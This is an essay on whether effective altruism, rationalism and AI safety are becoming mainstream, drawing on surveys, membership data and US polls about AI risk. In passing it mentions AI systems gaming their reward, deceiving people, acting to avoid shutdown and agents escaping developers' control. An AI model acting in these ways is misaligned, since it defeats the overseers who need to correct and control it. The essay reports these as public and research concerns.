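# Whether AI safety and effective altruism will become mainstream, and what earlier movements suggest

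## What would count as becoming mainstream?

The effective altruism, rationalist and AI safety movements developed together in the first two decades of this century, mostly in Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area and online. Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and the community that pursues it. Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong and its effort to reason better. It has little to do with the philosophical doctrine that knowledge comes from reason rather than the senses. AI safety is research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

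All three movements began small, with unusually well-educated members who often belonged to more than one of them. Whether they will become mainstream depends a good deal on what one counts, because a movement's name, membership, ideas and policies can spread at very different speeds.

### Where the three communities came from

LessWrong grew out of a shortage of AI safety researchers. Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, ran a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change, and despaired of how its members argued. He was also making less progress than he wanted on how to make a very capable AI safe. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills that such research needs, hoping to find and train people who could do it. From November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers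 of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human error and how to correct it. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first content of LessWrong, a site open to other writers. Activity slumped in 2015 and 2016, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* attributes the recovery to a new team that rebuilt the site in 2017.

Yudkowsky stated the motive openly in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He described his own organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as an extreme case of a cause that needs clear-thinking supporters. After years of slow progress, he had set about "creating rationalists". He expected many of them to work on something else, and thought that was fine.

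EA started from moral philosophy. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a good suit to save a child from drowning in a pond should also give up luxuries to save children dying of poverty far away. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applied the argument to himself. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that a professor who kept living like a student could give about £1 million over a lifetime, enough for some 42,000 cures. In November 2009 Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. Giving What We Can's *Our history* records 64 members and $21 million in pledges after a year.

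In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who came from finance, had already set up GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar. The movement's name came last and partly by accident. Seventeen people chose it by vote in December 2011 for an umbrella organisation that its founders did not expect the public to notice, as MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

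AI safety has more varied origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both treated a future machine with general intelligence as a threat to human survival. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds older roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering, which studies why complex industrial systems fail. In 2016, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which identified five engineering problems: unwanted side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision of work too extensive for people to check, exploration without accidents, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training. Researchers could work on any of these without believing that AI might end humanity, which opened the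 field to people with no ties to EA or LessWrong.

### What they share

The overlap is easiest to see in who used the same forum or attended the same event. Users of Felificia, an early online forum for utilitarians, included Ord, MacAskill, several people who later became AI researchers, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who became a large EA donor before his exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. In 2013 the first EA Summit brought together staff of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught LessWrong-style reasoning in workshops. The keynote speakers included Singer, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

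They also share funders. In 2011 GiveWell began a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which from around 2014 put growing sums into reducing risks to humanity's survival. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists Coefficient Giving among the field's grantmakers. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker on the paper's list, had given LessWrong about $1.5 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. The list also includes the British government's AI Security Institute, so the field no longer relies only on private donors.

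Observers disagree about whether all this amounts to one movement. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions through which these circles recruit and form their views. They concluded that the circles had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of deciding what is true. The blogger Venkatesh Rao goes further in *EA Safety* (2026), grouping philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation". He argues that there is no formal membership and that disputes about who belongs are fruitless. By contrast, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by an effective altruist, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

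Both descriptions can be right if the movements merged in earlier years and are drifting apart now. But Rao's grouping is a poor unit for judging how far each has spread, because a law on AI testing would count as a success for the whole group even if no one had joined Giving What We Can that year.

### Five measures

*Awareness* is the share of people who can say roughly what an idea or movement is. Recognising the name is weaker evidence, because people may think they recognise a term made of ordinary words, such as "effective altruism", without having heard it before. A fair test therefore needs a follow-up question asking what the term means. A reasonable bar for mainstream awareness is that most adults pass.

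*Agreement* is the share of people who endorse an idea when asked. Agreeing takes no effort, and the share depends on the idea. Many people will accept that some charities do more good than others but balk at the claim that people born ten thousand years from now matter as much as their neighbours. Effective altruists commonly hold both ideas.

*Salience* is the weight people give an issue compared with others. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison (2024), writing for Good Authority, stress that it is relative because time and attention are limited, so a pandemic can make voters stop thinking about immigration without changing anyone's opinion of it. Salience is also hard to measure. When pollsters ask for the country's most important problem, the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly they think things are going. When pollsters ask how important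 each issue is, respondents can call everything very important.

A policy with majority support can fail for decades if the issue isn't salient enough for its supporters to act on it. Kustov and Dennison point to gun control and easier legal immigration in the United States, which have majority support in polls but stall in Congress because the opponents, though fewer, base their votes on the issue, donate money and write letters about it.

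*Active membership* is the number of people who do something for the movement, such as by keeping a pledge, taking a job, running a local group or turning up at a protest. The threshold for counting as mainstream has to be low here, because even mass mobilisations rarely involve more than a few per cent of a population, and people who are ready to take part often never do, as the social psychologist Bert Klandermans notes in *Collective Action* (2015). The economist Mancur Olson gave one reason. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everybody breathes it, including those who stayed at home, so a calculating sympathiser will stay at home. Safe AI is the same kind of good. Klandermans thinks Olson explains why people abstain much better than why anyone takes part, and puts more weight on anger, a sense of belonging, and being asked by someone they know. On either account, membership will lag far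 behind agreement. Even one per cent of American adults, more than two and a half million people, would be an enormous movement.

*Institutional adoption* is an idea's entry into laws, professional standards, budgets or company rules. It can happen well before the public accepts the idea. The leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities in a model should trigger which precautions. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper sharply critical of the field, observes that AI safety's way of assessing catastrophic harm shaped these documents, and criticizes them for coming from internal design rather than democratic deliberation. That seems a fair description of how the idea got in. Such adoption is also fragile, since whoever writes a rule in private can usually change it without consulting anyone else. A stricter test is whether a rule survives a change of government or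 management, and whether it binds people who never shared the ideas behind it.

Two cases show how widely the measures can differ. The first is evidence-based medicine, the practice of choosing treatments by the results of clinical trials and careful reviews of those trials. Most patients assume their pills have been tested, but few could name a founder of the movement that pressed doctors to work this way, and hardly any have joined a group to support it. Agreement and institutional adoption are about as high as they get for any movement. Public membership is close to zero, but people in medicine have little reason to mind.

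EA had nearly the opposite experience in September 2026. The US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and another senior Pentagon official called its ideology dangerous. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the attacks as a way of discrediting worry about AI before it leads to legislation, and ask whether they will neutralise EA or give it its biggest platform yet. They might do both. Someone who first hears of EA through such a post learns that it exists and that important people dislike it, but may never hear about the blindness cures. The attacks therefore raise name recognition more than awareness in the stricter sense, and may well reduce agreement.

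*Changing Minds*, a study of American movements since the 1930s by the sociologists Polletta and Amenta, argues that changes in belief and everyday behaviour sometimes help bring about new policy and sometimes happen without any. So a rise on one measure is weak evidence of a rise on the next.

### Elite movements and mass movements

An elite movement recruits mainly among highly educated or influential people and works mainly by persuading them. A mass movement relies on large numbers of ordinary participants. Size alone does not determine which kind a movement is. Ten thousand economists who advise finance ministries are still an elite, while a dozen people protesting outside an AI company are trying to build a mass movement, even though few have joined so far.

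According to Klandermans, people usually turn to disruptive protest because they lack access to politics. AI safety had access early. Ahmed and colleagues found members of the community across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could keep feeding their ideas into the wider discussion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their study for the "outsized policy sway of a relatively small group", and proposes formal disclosure rules so that outsiders can check the group's claims. A group with that kind of influence has little reason to organise mass protests, but it does have reason to fear losing its access to officials. This makes the Pentagon's slogans a more serious matter than bad publicity.

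The political scientist Thomas Rochon, whose work Klandermans discusses, draws a similar line between "critical communities", which develop new ideas, and social movements, which try to win acceptance for them. LessWrong is close to a pure critical community. EA has always both developed ideas and recruited people. AI safety now contains both kinds of people, and they do not always want the same things. The distinction matters in practice because some ideas that thrive in a critical community, such as the importance of well-calibrated probabilities, are hard to rally a crowd around.

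### A different answer for each

Applying each measure to each community turns "will it become mainstream?" into fifteen questions. The table lists the kind of evidence that would support a yes to each.

| | Effective altruism | Rationalism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People can explain that it means looking for the ways to do the most good | People connect the word with LessWrong or its methods | People can say what harms the field tries to prevent |
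| Agreement | Donors accept that results should guide giving | People accept that they should revise beliefs as evidence comes in | People accept that advanced AI could do severe harm and needs limits |
| Salience | Results outweigh habit and personal ties when people give | People change how they make decisions that matter to them | Voters weigh AI against prices, health care and immigration |
| Active membership | Pledges, careers, local groups | Writing, meetups, workshops | Research posts, campaigning, protest |
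| Institutional adoption | Foundations and aid agencies rank programmes by good done per dollar | Schools, firms and governments teach or use its methods | Laws, technical standards and company rules require safeguards |

The cells are not equally important to the people concerned. MacAskill wanted a definition of EA broad enough for people with many different moral views to endorse, yet definite enough to help them do more good. By that definition, a foundation that moves its budget to better programmes has adopted the central idea, even if nobody on its board has heard of the movement. Members of Giving What We Can promise a tenth of their income, which is a large enough commitment to keep membership low even where many people agree with the idea.

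Rationalism could succeed with almost no visible sign of its influence. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay imagined campaigners for quite different causes, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, sharing teaching material on clear thinking, with no cause keeping all the benefit of its own work. If that happened on a large scale, people wouldn't trace it back to a blog. That makes rationalism's success the hardest of the three to judge, since people were already trying to think clearly before 2006 and a general improvement would have many possible explanations.

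For AI safety, institutional adoption matters most, because the aim is to keep dangerous systems from causing disasters, and companies and governments decide what gets built and released. Members and voters matter as a means of influencing them. Support is hard to measure because the phrase "AI safety" can spread while its meaning is diluted. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that the most digestible reading on AI risks in a popular introductory course covered discrimination, copyright and autonomous vehicle faults before anything the essay's author regards as a real risk, and that impressive graduates seemed not to know that anyone worried about human extinction. That is one person's experience, and other people would call the broader syllabus an improvement. But a count of people who "support AI safety" will include both those who want fewer biased hiring tools and those who want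 to halt the largest training runs, and the two groups may disagree over the first bill that requires sacrifices.

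## How far have effective altruism and rationalism spread?

Very few Americans can say what effective altruism is, though a fair number think they have heard of it. The best evidence comes from Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. The second wave surveyed about 5,600 people from February to April 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. They estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, and that 8% would claim to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up.

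### Who really knows what EA is

Pulse deals with this kind of bluffing, most of it probably innocent, by asking people to explain what EA is. Respondents first tick the terms they recognise in a list that includes EA, better-known terms such as evidence-based medicine, and invented terms. Those who tick EA then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it. Those who say they do must write a short explanation, which the researchers judge by two standards.

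An explanation meets the stringent standard if it clearly refers to someone associated with EA or to one of its core ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through donations or a career. Someone who knows only about a scandal can therefore meet it. The permissive standard also includes vaguer answers that hint at the right ideas. Definitions copied from the web don't count.

Between 1 and 2% of adults, or roughly 2.7 to 5.4 million people, know what EA is by the permissive standard, and just under 1% do by the stringent one. The first wave, in summer 2024, gave much the same results.

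People's explanations are a better guide than subtracting the 8% from the 12%, which would leave 4%, at least twice as many people as could explain the term even loosely. Subtraction is unreliable because some phrases produce more false recognition than others. "Effective giving" scored 21%, presumably because the words are familiar and the idea is appealing. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, scored only 5%, which is lower than the invented term.

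The movement's organisations are no better known. About 6% of adults claimed to have heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, against 63% for Doctors Without Borders. Only 1 to 2% claimed to recognise William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, about the same as for a made-up person. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company's collapse did EA the most harm, reached 20%, making him the best-known person from EA's circles apart from the heads of AI companies.

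Awareness of EA is much higher in some groups than the national average. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know of EA, and awareness rose with income and education. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions separate work suggesting that awareness could average more than 10% at elite American universities. EA groups have long chosen to focus on these universities, so the pattern is roughly what their recruiting would produce.

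### Has awareness risen or fallen?

Older polls give higher figures, but few of them are comparable. YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA, based on a survey of 1,000 people without checking their answers. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, Rethink Priorities called this "exceptionally unlikely to be true" and noted that 19% of respondents in its own 2022 survey had also claimed to be familiar with EA before it checked their answers.

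That 2022 survey is the harder case because it did check understanding. It questioned 6,130 people in April, seven months before FTX went bankrupt, and found awareness of 6.7% by a permissive standard and 2.6% by a stringent one. The apparent steep fall from these figures to Pulse's may partly reflect a difference in the checks. In 2022, everyone who ticked "effective altruism" had to explain it, including people who had just said they didn't really know what it meant. Many of them worked out a decent definition from the two words. Pulse doesn't ask for an explanation from people who say they lack a basic understanding, so there is less chance of passing by guessing.

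The 2022 researchers also doubted some of the answers that met the stringent standard. Of the respondents who gave those answers, 10.4% claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", a term so obscure that hardly anyone could have come across it, compared with 2.8% of the whole sample. The researchers suspected that some respondents had looked up effective altruism before explaining it, and thought the true figure might be nearer 2%.

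In October 2023, almost a year after the FTX collapse, a further survey found that 16% of respondents claimed awareness, about 3% passed a first set of checks and about 1% passed a stricter set. That rules out a surge of public awareness caused by the scandal, but not a small rise or fall, which is very hard to detect when the starting point is 1% or 2%. The safest conclusion is that awareness stayed at that level from 2022 to early 2025.

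Pulse's second wave ended more than a year before the Trump administration began attacking EA in September 2026. At that point, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) still introduced EA to Axios readers as obscure. No one appears to have run a survey with Pulse's checks since then, so the effect of the publicity on awareness is unknown.

*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), published in Peter Singer's newsletter, cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. This may well be true, but it doesn't show how many people are familiar with them. If the share is still 1 to 2%, EA's supporters among them could be less than 1% of the country.

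### What people think when someone explains it

Pulse also gave a short description of EA to respondents who had not heard of it. It described effective altruists as people who use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, such as by working out which charities achieve most per dollar. It named global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI as the main causes. In 2025, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. In the first wave, about seven months earlier, 64% had been positive. The fall was sharpest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. By 2025, half of Republicans were positive, compared with two-thirds of Democrats.

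These are good numbers for a movement that most respondents had just heard of for the first time, but the description they read didn't mention any demands on them. Support was lower for the more demanding side of EA, which the first wave had also covered. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* reports that most adults rejected the view that most Americans, being rich by world standards, could give 10% of their income to people in poor countries and that it would be good if they did. Part of the reason may be that respondents at every income level probably underestimated how well off they were compared with the rest of the world.

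Their choice of causes was conventional too. About 69% would favour donations to cancer research over donations to global health and poverty. Of the 54% who had given to charity in the past year, only 2% had used a recognised charity evaluator. That is about 1% of all adults, so checking a charity's results is about as rare as knowing about EA.

Most people who already knew of EA liked it. In the second wave, 65 to 70% of them were positive about it and 20 to 28% were negative. Percentages like these are based on very few people, though. In the first wave, only 73 of nearly 4,900 respondents met either standard of awareness.

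Among them, criticism of EA is clearly linked to FTX. In the second wave, people who met the stringent standard and had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who hadn't. But the news may not have turned admirers into critics, because some of the critics may have heard of EA only through the scandal, as Jamie Elsey, who ran the analysis, pointed out in the discussion of Elsey and Moss (2025), *Wave 2 of Pulse*.

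### Growth, collapse and recovery

The collapse of FTX did its main damage inside the movement. EA grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse hurt it badly, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a news agency report. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed members a year after the bankruptcy, in December 2023 and January 2024, and found that they had become less satisfied with the community. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences, forum and introductory courses, and engagement with most of its programmes declined moderately in both 2023 and 2024. FTX is the obvious explanation, though EA would probably have lost some members anyway as they moved towards careers in AI.

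The trend turned in 2025. CEA groups the people who use its programmes by how involved they are, and every group grew by 20 to 25%, well above the target of 7.5 to 10%. The broadest group, which people can enter by reading three pages of the introductory website, grew from about 47,000 people worldwide to 58,000. Of these, about 10,000 were engaged in a more lasting way, for example by finishing a course, of whom CEA judged that about 4,900 had begun to act on EA's principles in some substantial way.

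Conferences and courses accounted for much of the growth. Attendance at EA Global, the main conference series, rose by 28% to 2,943, and attendance at online events more than doubled. Use of the EA Forum barely changed, with logged-in users up by 1% and the number who both read widely and posted down from 1,809 to 1,798. CEA achieved these results while its running costs rose by less than 1% on a like-for-like basis. However, CEA is evaluating its own programmes, and part of the growth was a recovery from two bad years.

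The recovery seems to have continued into 2026. In the AFP report that eNCA carried, CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in October.

EA's budget could keep growing for years without the movement gaining members, provided a few very large donors stay interested. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, provisionally estimated that total donations to highly effective organisations rose by about 40% in a year, to nearly $2 billion. The pledgers and donors who use Giving What We Can record about $80 million in donations a year, or about 4% of that total.

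### Who the members are

The most complete data on effective altruism's members comes from the EA Survey, which anyone in the community can fill in. The 2024 edition had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*. About 69% were men and 75% were white. A quarter were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, far above typical national rates. A smaller share leaned left than in earlier years, a larger share was in the centre, and 7.3% called themselves libertarian. People who fill in a long survey about their movement are likely to be its keener members, so casual members may differ.

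The median age of survey respondents rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024. It would have risen by ten years if the same people had responded every time. New people are therefore still joining, but too few of them are young enough to keep the median from rising.

EA may have fewer women than men mainly because fewer women have heard of it, rather than because women turn it down. Men outnumber women among members by more than two to one, which is close to the gap in awareness that Pulse found among the public. Women who heard the description of EA liked it somewhat more than the population as a whole did. The comparison between membership and awareness is rough, since the community is international and the 2022 survey found a smaller gap in awareness (3.0% of men and 2.1% of women).

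### How long would it take to reach one per cent?

Giving What We Can's pledge, which is meant to last for life, is the strictest measure of membership. Giving What We Can (2026), a strategy document, reports that the organisation passed 10,000 pledgers in 2025, with 1,080 new pledges that year, up 24% on 2024. The organisation aims for about 1,500 new pledges in 2026, 40% more than in 2025, and a total of a million pledgers by 2040.

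How soon pledgers could reach 2.7 million, or about one per cent of American adults, depends heavily on what one assumes will keep growing. The 1,080 new pledges raised the total by about 12%, so one possibility is that the total goes on growing by 12% a year. Another is that the number of *new* pledges keeps rising by 24% a year, as it did in 2025. The total after *n* years would then be

10,000 + 1,080 × (1.24 + 1.24² + … + 1.24ⁿ).

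The third possibility uses the same calculation, with 1.40 in place of 1.24. The results below count from the end of 2025, assuming at first that no pledger ever drops out.

| What grows each year | Years to 2.7 million | Year reached | New pledges in that year | Years if 5% drop out annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pledgers, by 12% | 50 | 2075 | about 310,000 | 83 |
| New pledges, by 24% | 29 | 2054 | about 550,000 | 30 |
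| New pledges, by 40% | 20 | 2045 | about 900,000 | 20 |

The calculation favors EA in several ways. It counts pledgers worldwide as if they were all American, holds the US population constant, and assumes that the millionth person is as easy to persuade as the ten-thousandth. It also counts everyone who has signed, whether or not they give. Giving What We Can has donation records for only about 30% of its pledgers. It has weak evidence that many of the rest are not keeping the pledge, and even weaker evidence that many are keeping it without reporting their donations.

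Giving What We Can found in its 2025 evaluation that pledgers were leaving faster than it had previously estimated. The illustrative 5% dropout rate in the table adds 33 years to the slowest path but almost nothing to the other two. On those two, new pledges multiply so fast that most pledgers at any moment have joined recently and have had little time to leave. On the slowest path, every departure also removes some of the base from which later growth comes.

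The main question is whether rapid growth can last. Giving What We Can grew by an average of 40% a year, from 64 members after its first year to 10,000 in 2025, but much of that growth came when it was so small that a few dozen recruits made a large difference. Its growth officer says that the 1,500 new pledges planned for 2026 would only roughly match its best year so far. If the number of new pledges then rose by 40% every year, there would be about 590,000 pledgers by the end of 2040 and a million only in 2042, so meeting the official goal would require even faster growth at some point.

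Awareness would also have to rise. Otherwise, nearly all of the roughly 2.7 million people who can now explain EA, on the stricter standard, would have to give away a tenth of their income. About 30% of the new pledges in 2025 came from booths at EA conferences and partnerships with like-minded organisations, channels that mostly reach people already close to the movement. In the discussion of a later Pulse report by Rethink Priorities, one organiser said that, in response to the low American figures, their group had commissioned a Dutch survey and moved some resources from deepening existing members' involvement to finding new audiences.

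### Rationalism's readers

There is no survey like Pulse for rationalism, and one would be awkward to design because a philosophy graduate who defined the word correctly would probably be thinking of Descartes rather than the present-day movement.

The closest thing to a census of rationalists is the survey LessWrong's readers run. About 1,500 people took it in 2014. In 2016 the organisers sought out readers who had left for other blogs, and got about 3,100 responses. In 2023 they got 558. The site was recovering for most of that period, so the drop probably reflects how widely people advertised the survey more than a fall in readership. But even the best year suggests a community in the thousands, plus a larger number of silent readers.

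Individual writers have reached a wider audience than LessWrong has. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who first became known on LessWrong, received about 8,000 responses to a 2020 reader survey on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Many of those readers would not call themselves rationalists. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words that he published free online between 2010 and 2015, imagines Harry with a scientific education and attracted readers who would not have read an essay on probability. Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, taught many of the same habits to a general audience in *The Scout Mindset* (2021).

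Yudkowsky, the rationalist community's best-known member, had his biggest success in bookshops with a book about AI rather than rationality. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, became a bestseller. It argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, the worry that had led him to teach rationality.

### What rationalists invented and what they passed on

Many of the ideas people associate with LessWrong predate it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did their main work on biases in judgement in the 1970s, and Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) reached millions of readers without help from the rationalist blogs. A manager's warning about confirmation bias in a meeting today is therefore not evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

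Forecasting has a similar history. Rationalists like to put numbers on their beliefs and check them later. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, published the standard way of scoring such forecasts in 1950. The score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do worst when they are confident and wrong. In the 2010s the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran large forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, and showed that some volunteers were consistently better than others and that a little training helped.

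The rationalists took up all this eagerly. They joined forecasting sites in large numbers, wrote about their own scores and made it normal in their circles to ask for a probability. Robin Hanson, who blogged with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, had been an early theorist of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. But the University of Iowa was already running an election market in 1988. Large commercial markets have since attracted a mass public, but much of their business comes from people who want to bet on sport and who may not have changed how they think.

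Some terms spread because a rationalist with a large readership wrote about them. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described the "motte and bailey", in which a debater makes a bold claim, retreats under attack to a modest one that nobody disputes, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. Alexander wrote about it in 2014, and the term is now common in online arguments. "Steelmanning", which means answering the strongest version of an opponent's view, is a catchy name for what philosophers had long called the principle of charity.

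Most of the community's own inventions have not spread far beyond it. The Center for Applied Rationality developed "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a further question whose answer would change both their minds. The technique is sensible, but few people outside these circles have tried it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues also developed a new theory of rational choice, in which an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure operates, including inside another agent's prediction of its choice. Academic philosophers now debate the theory, but it has no public following.

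"P(doom)" is the main exception. It means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe, and it began as slang among people who worried about AI, many of them on LessWrong. It reached newspapers in 2023. That year, two journalists asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for hers, and she said 15%.

The phrase "p(doom)" has spread further than the habit of calibrated forecasting behind it. A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a definite event and a date. The p(doom) figures people exchange look like calibrated forecasts but often specify neither, so nobody can find out who was right. One person may mean human extinction this century, while another means any disaster on the scale of a world war.

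## How far has concern about AI risk spread?

Polls about AI and human extinction can be as ambiguous as p(doom) figures. Even so, most Americans clearly worry about advanced AI and want the government to control it. Far fewer base their vote on this worry, and fewer still campaign about it. Companies and governments have adopted much of what AI safety researchers asked for.

### How many people expect extinction?

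In September 2026 the London firm Public First asked Americans, on behalf of Politico, how great a risk there was of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and 37% saw at least a significant one. Some respondents probably chose "moderate" because it sounded like a sensible middle position, though a moderate risk of losing everybody ought to be terrifying.

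Other pollsters have found figures ranging from 27%, in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), to 73%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months after the launch of ChatGPT, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a poll result between the two.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
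|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Ipsos | Published 17 May 2023 | US adults | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% believed it could |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | The size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
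| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Much of the difference between the polls probably comes from wording. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not The Argument's 27%. Timing may also account for some of the difference, since the September polls followed a summer of news about AI agents escaping their developers' control. But Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who expected more harm, 53%, had hardly changed since March.

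The 61% from 2023 and the 63% from 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show whether concern changed over those three years. YouGov offers a better comparison. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

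In March 2026 YouGov had also asked about the danger of "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is lower than even the conservatives' figure for AI. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so concern should have been higher on the broader question. The two surveys were six months apart, but naming AI probably gives people something more specific to picture.

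Fewer people know what AI systems can already do. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned in October 2025, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. But just under half could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer still its ability to act to avoid being shut down (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Both abilities are central worries of safety researchers. Awareness of AI safety is still far higher than awareness of effective altruism, although Pulse required people to explain the movement in their own words, which is harder than answering a question about AI.

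### Rules are more popular than a ban

Support for regulating AI is widespread and fairly steady. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative panel of US adults twice in 2026, interviewing most of the same people both times. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said so, and only 8% said it had done too much, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the later survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

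In late September, 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the Trump administration's main reason for not slowing down.

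Some of these questions include a tradeoff, which makes the answers more convincing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI development, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

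Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters from online panels about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

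In the same survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That number deserves less weight because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and nobody told these voters what an off switch might cost or whether engineers know how to build one.

In other polls, support for a halt fell between the two extremes. In Politico's survey, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. When slowing down is an option, many people who would otherwise choose to stop seem to choose it instead.

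This agreement covers much more than AI safety in the narrow sense. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to damage privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI.

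### Why does so little of this reach the ballot box?

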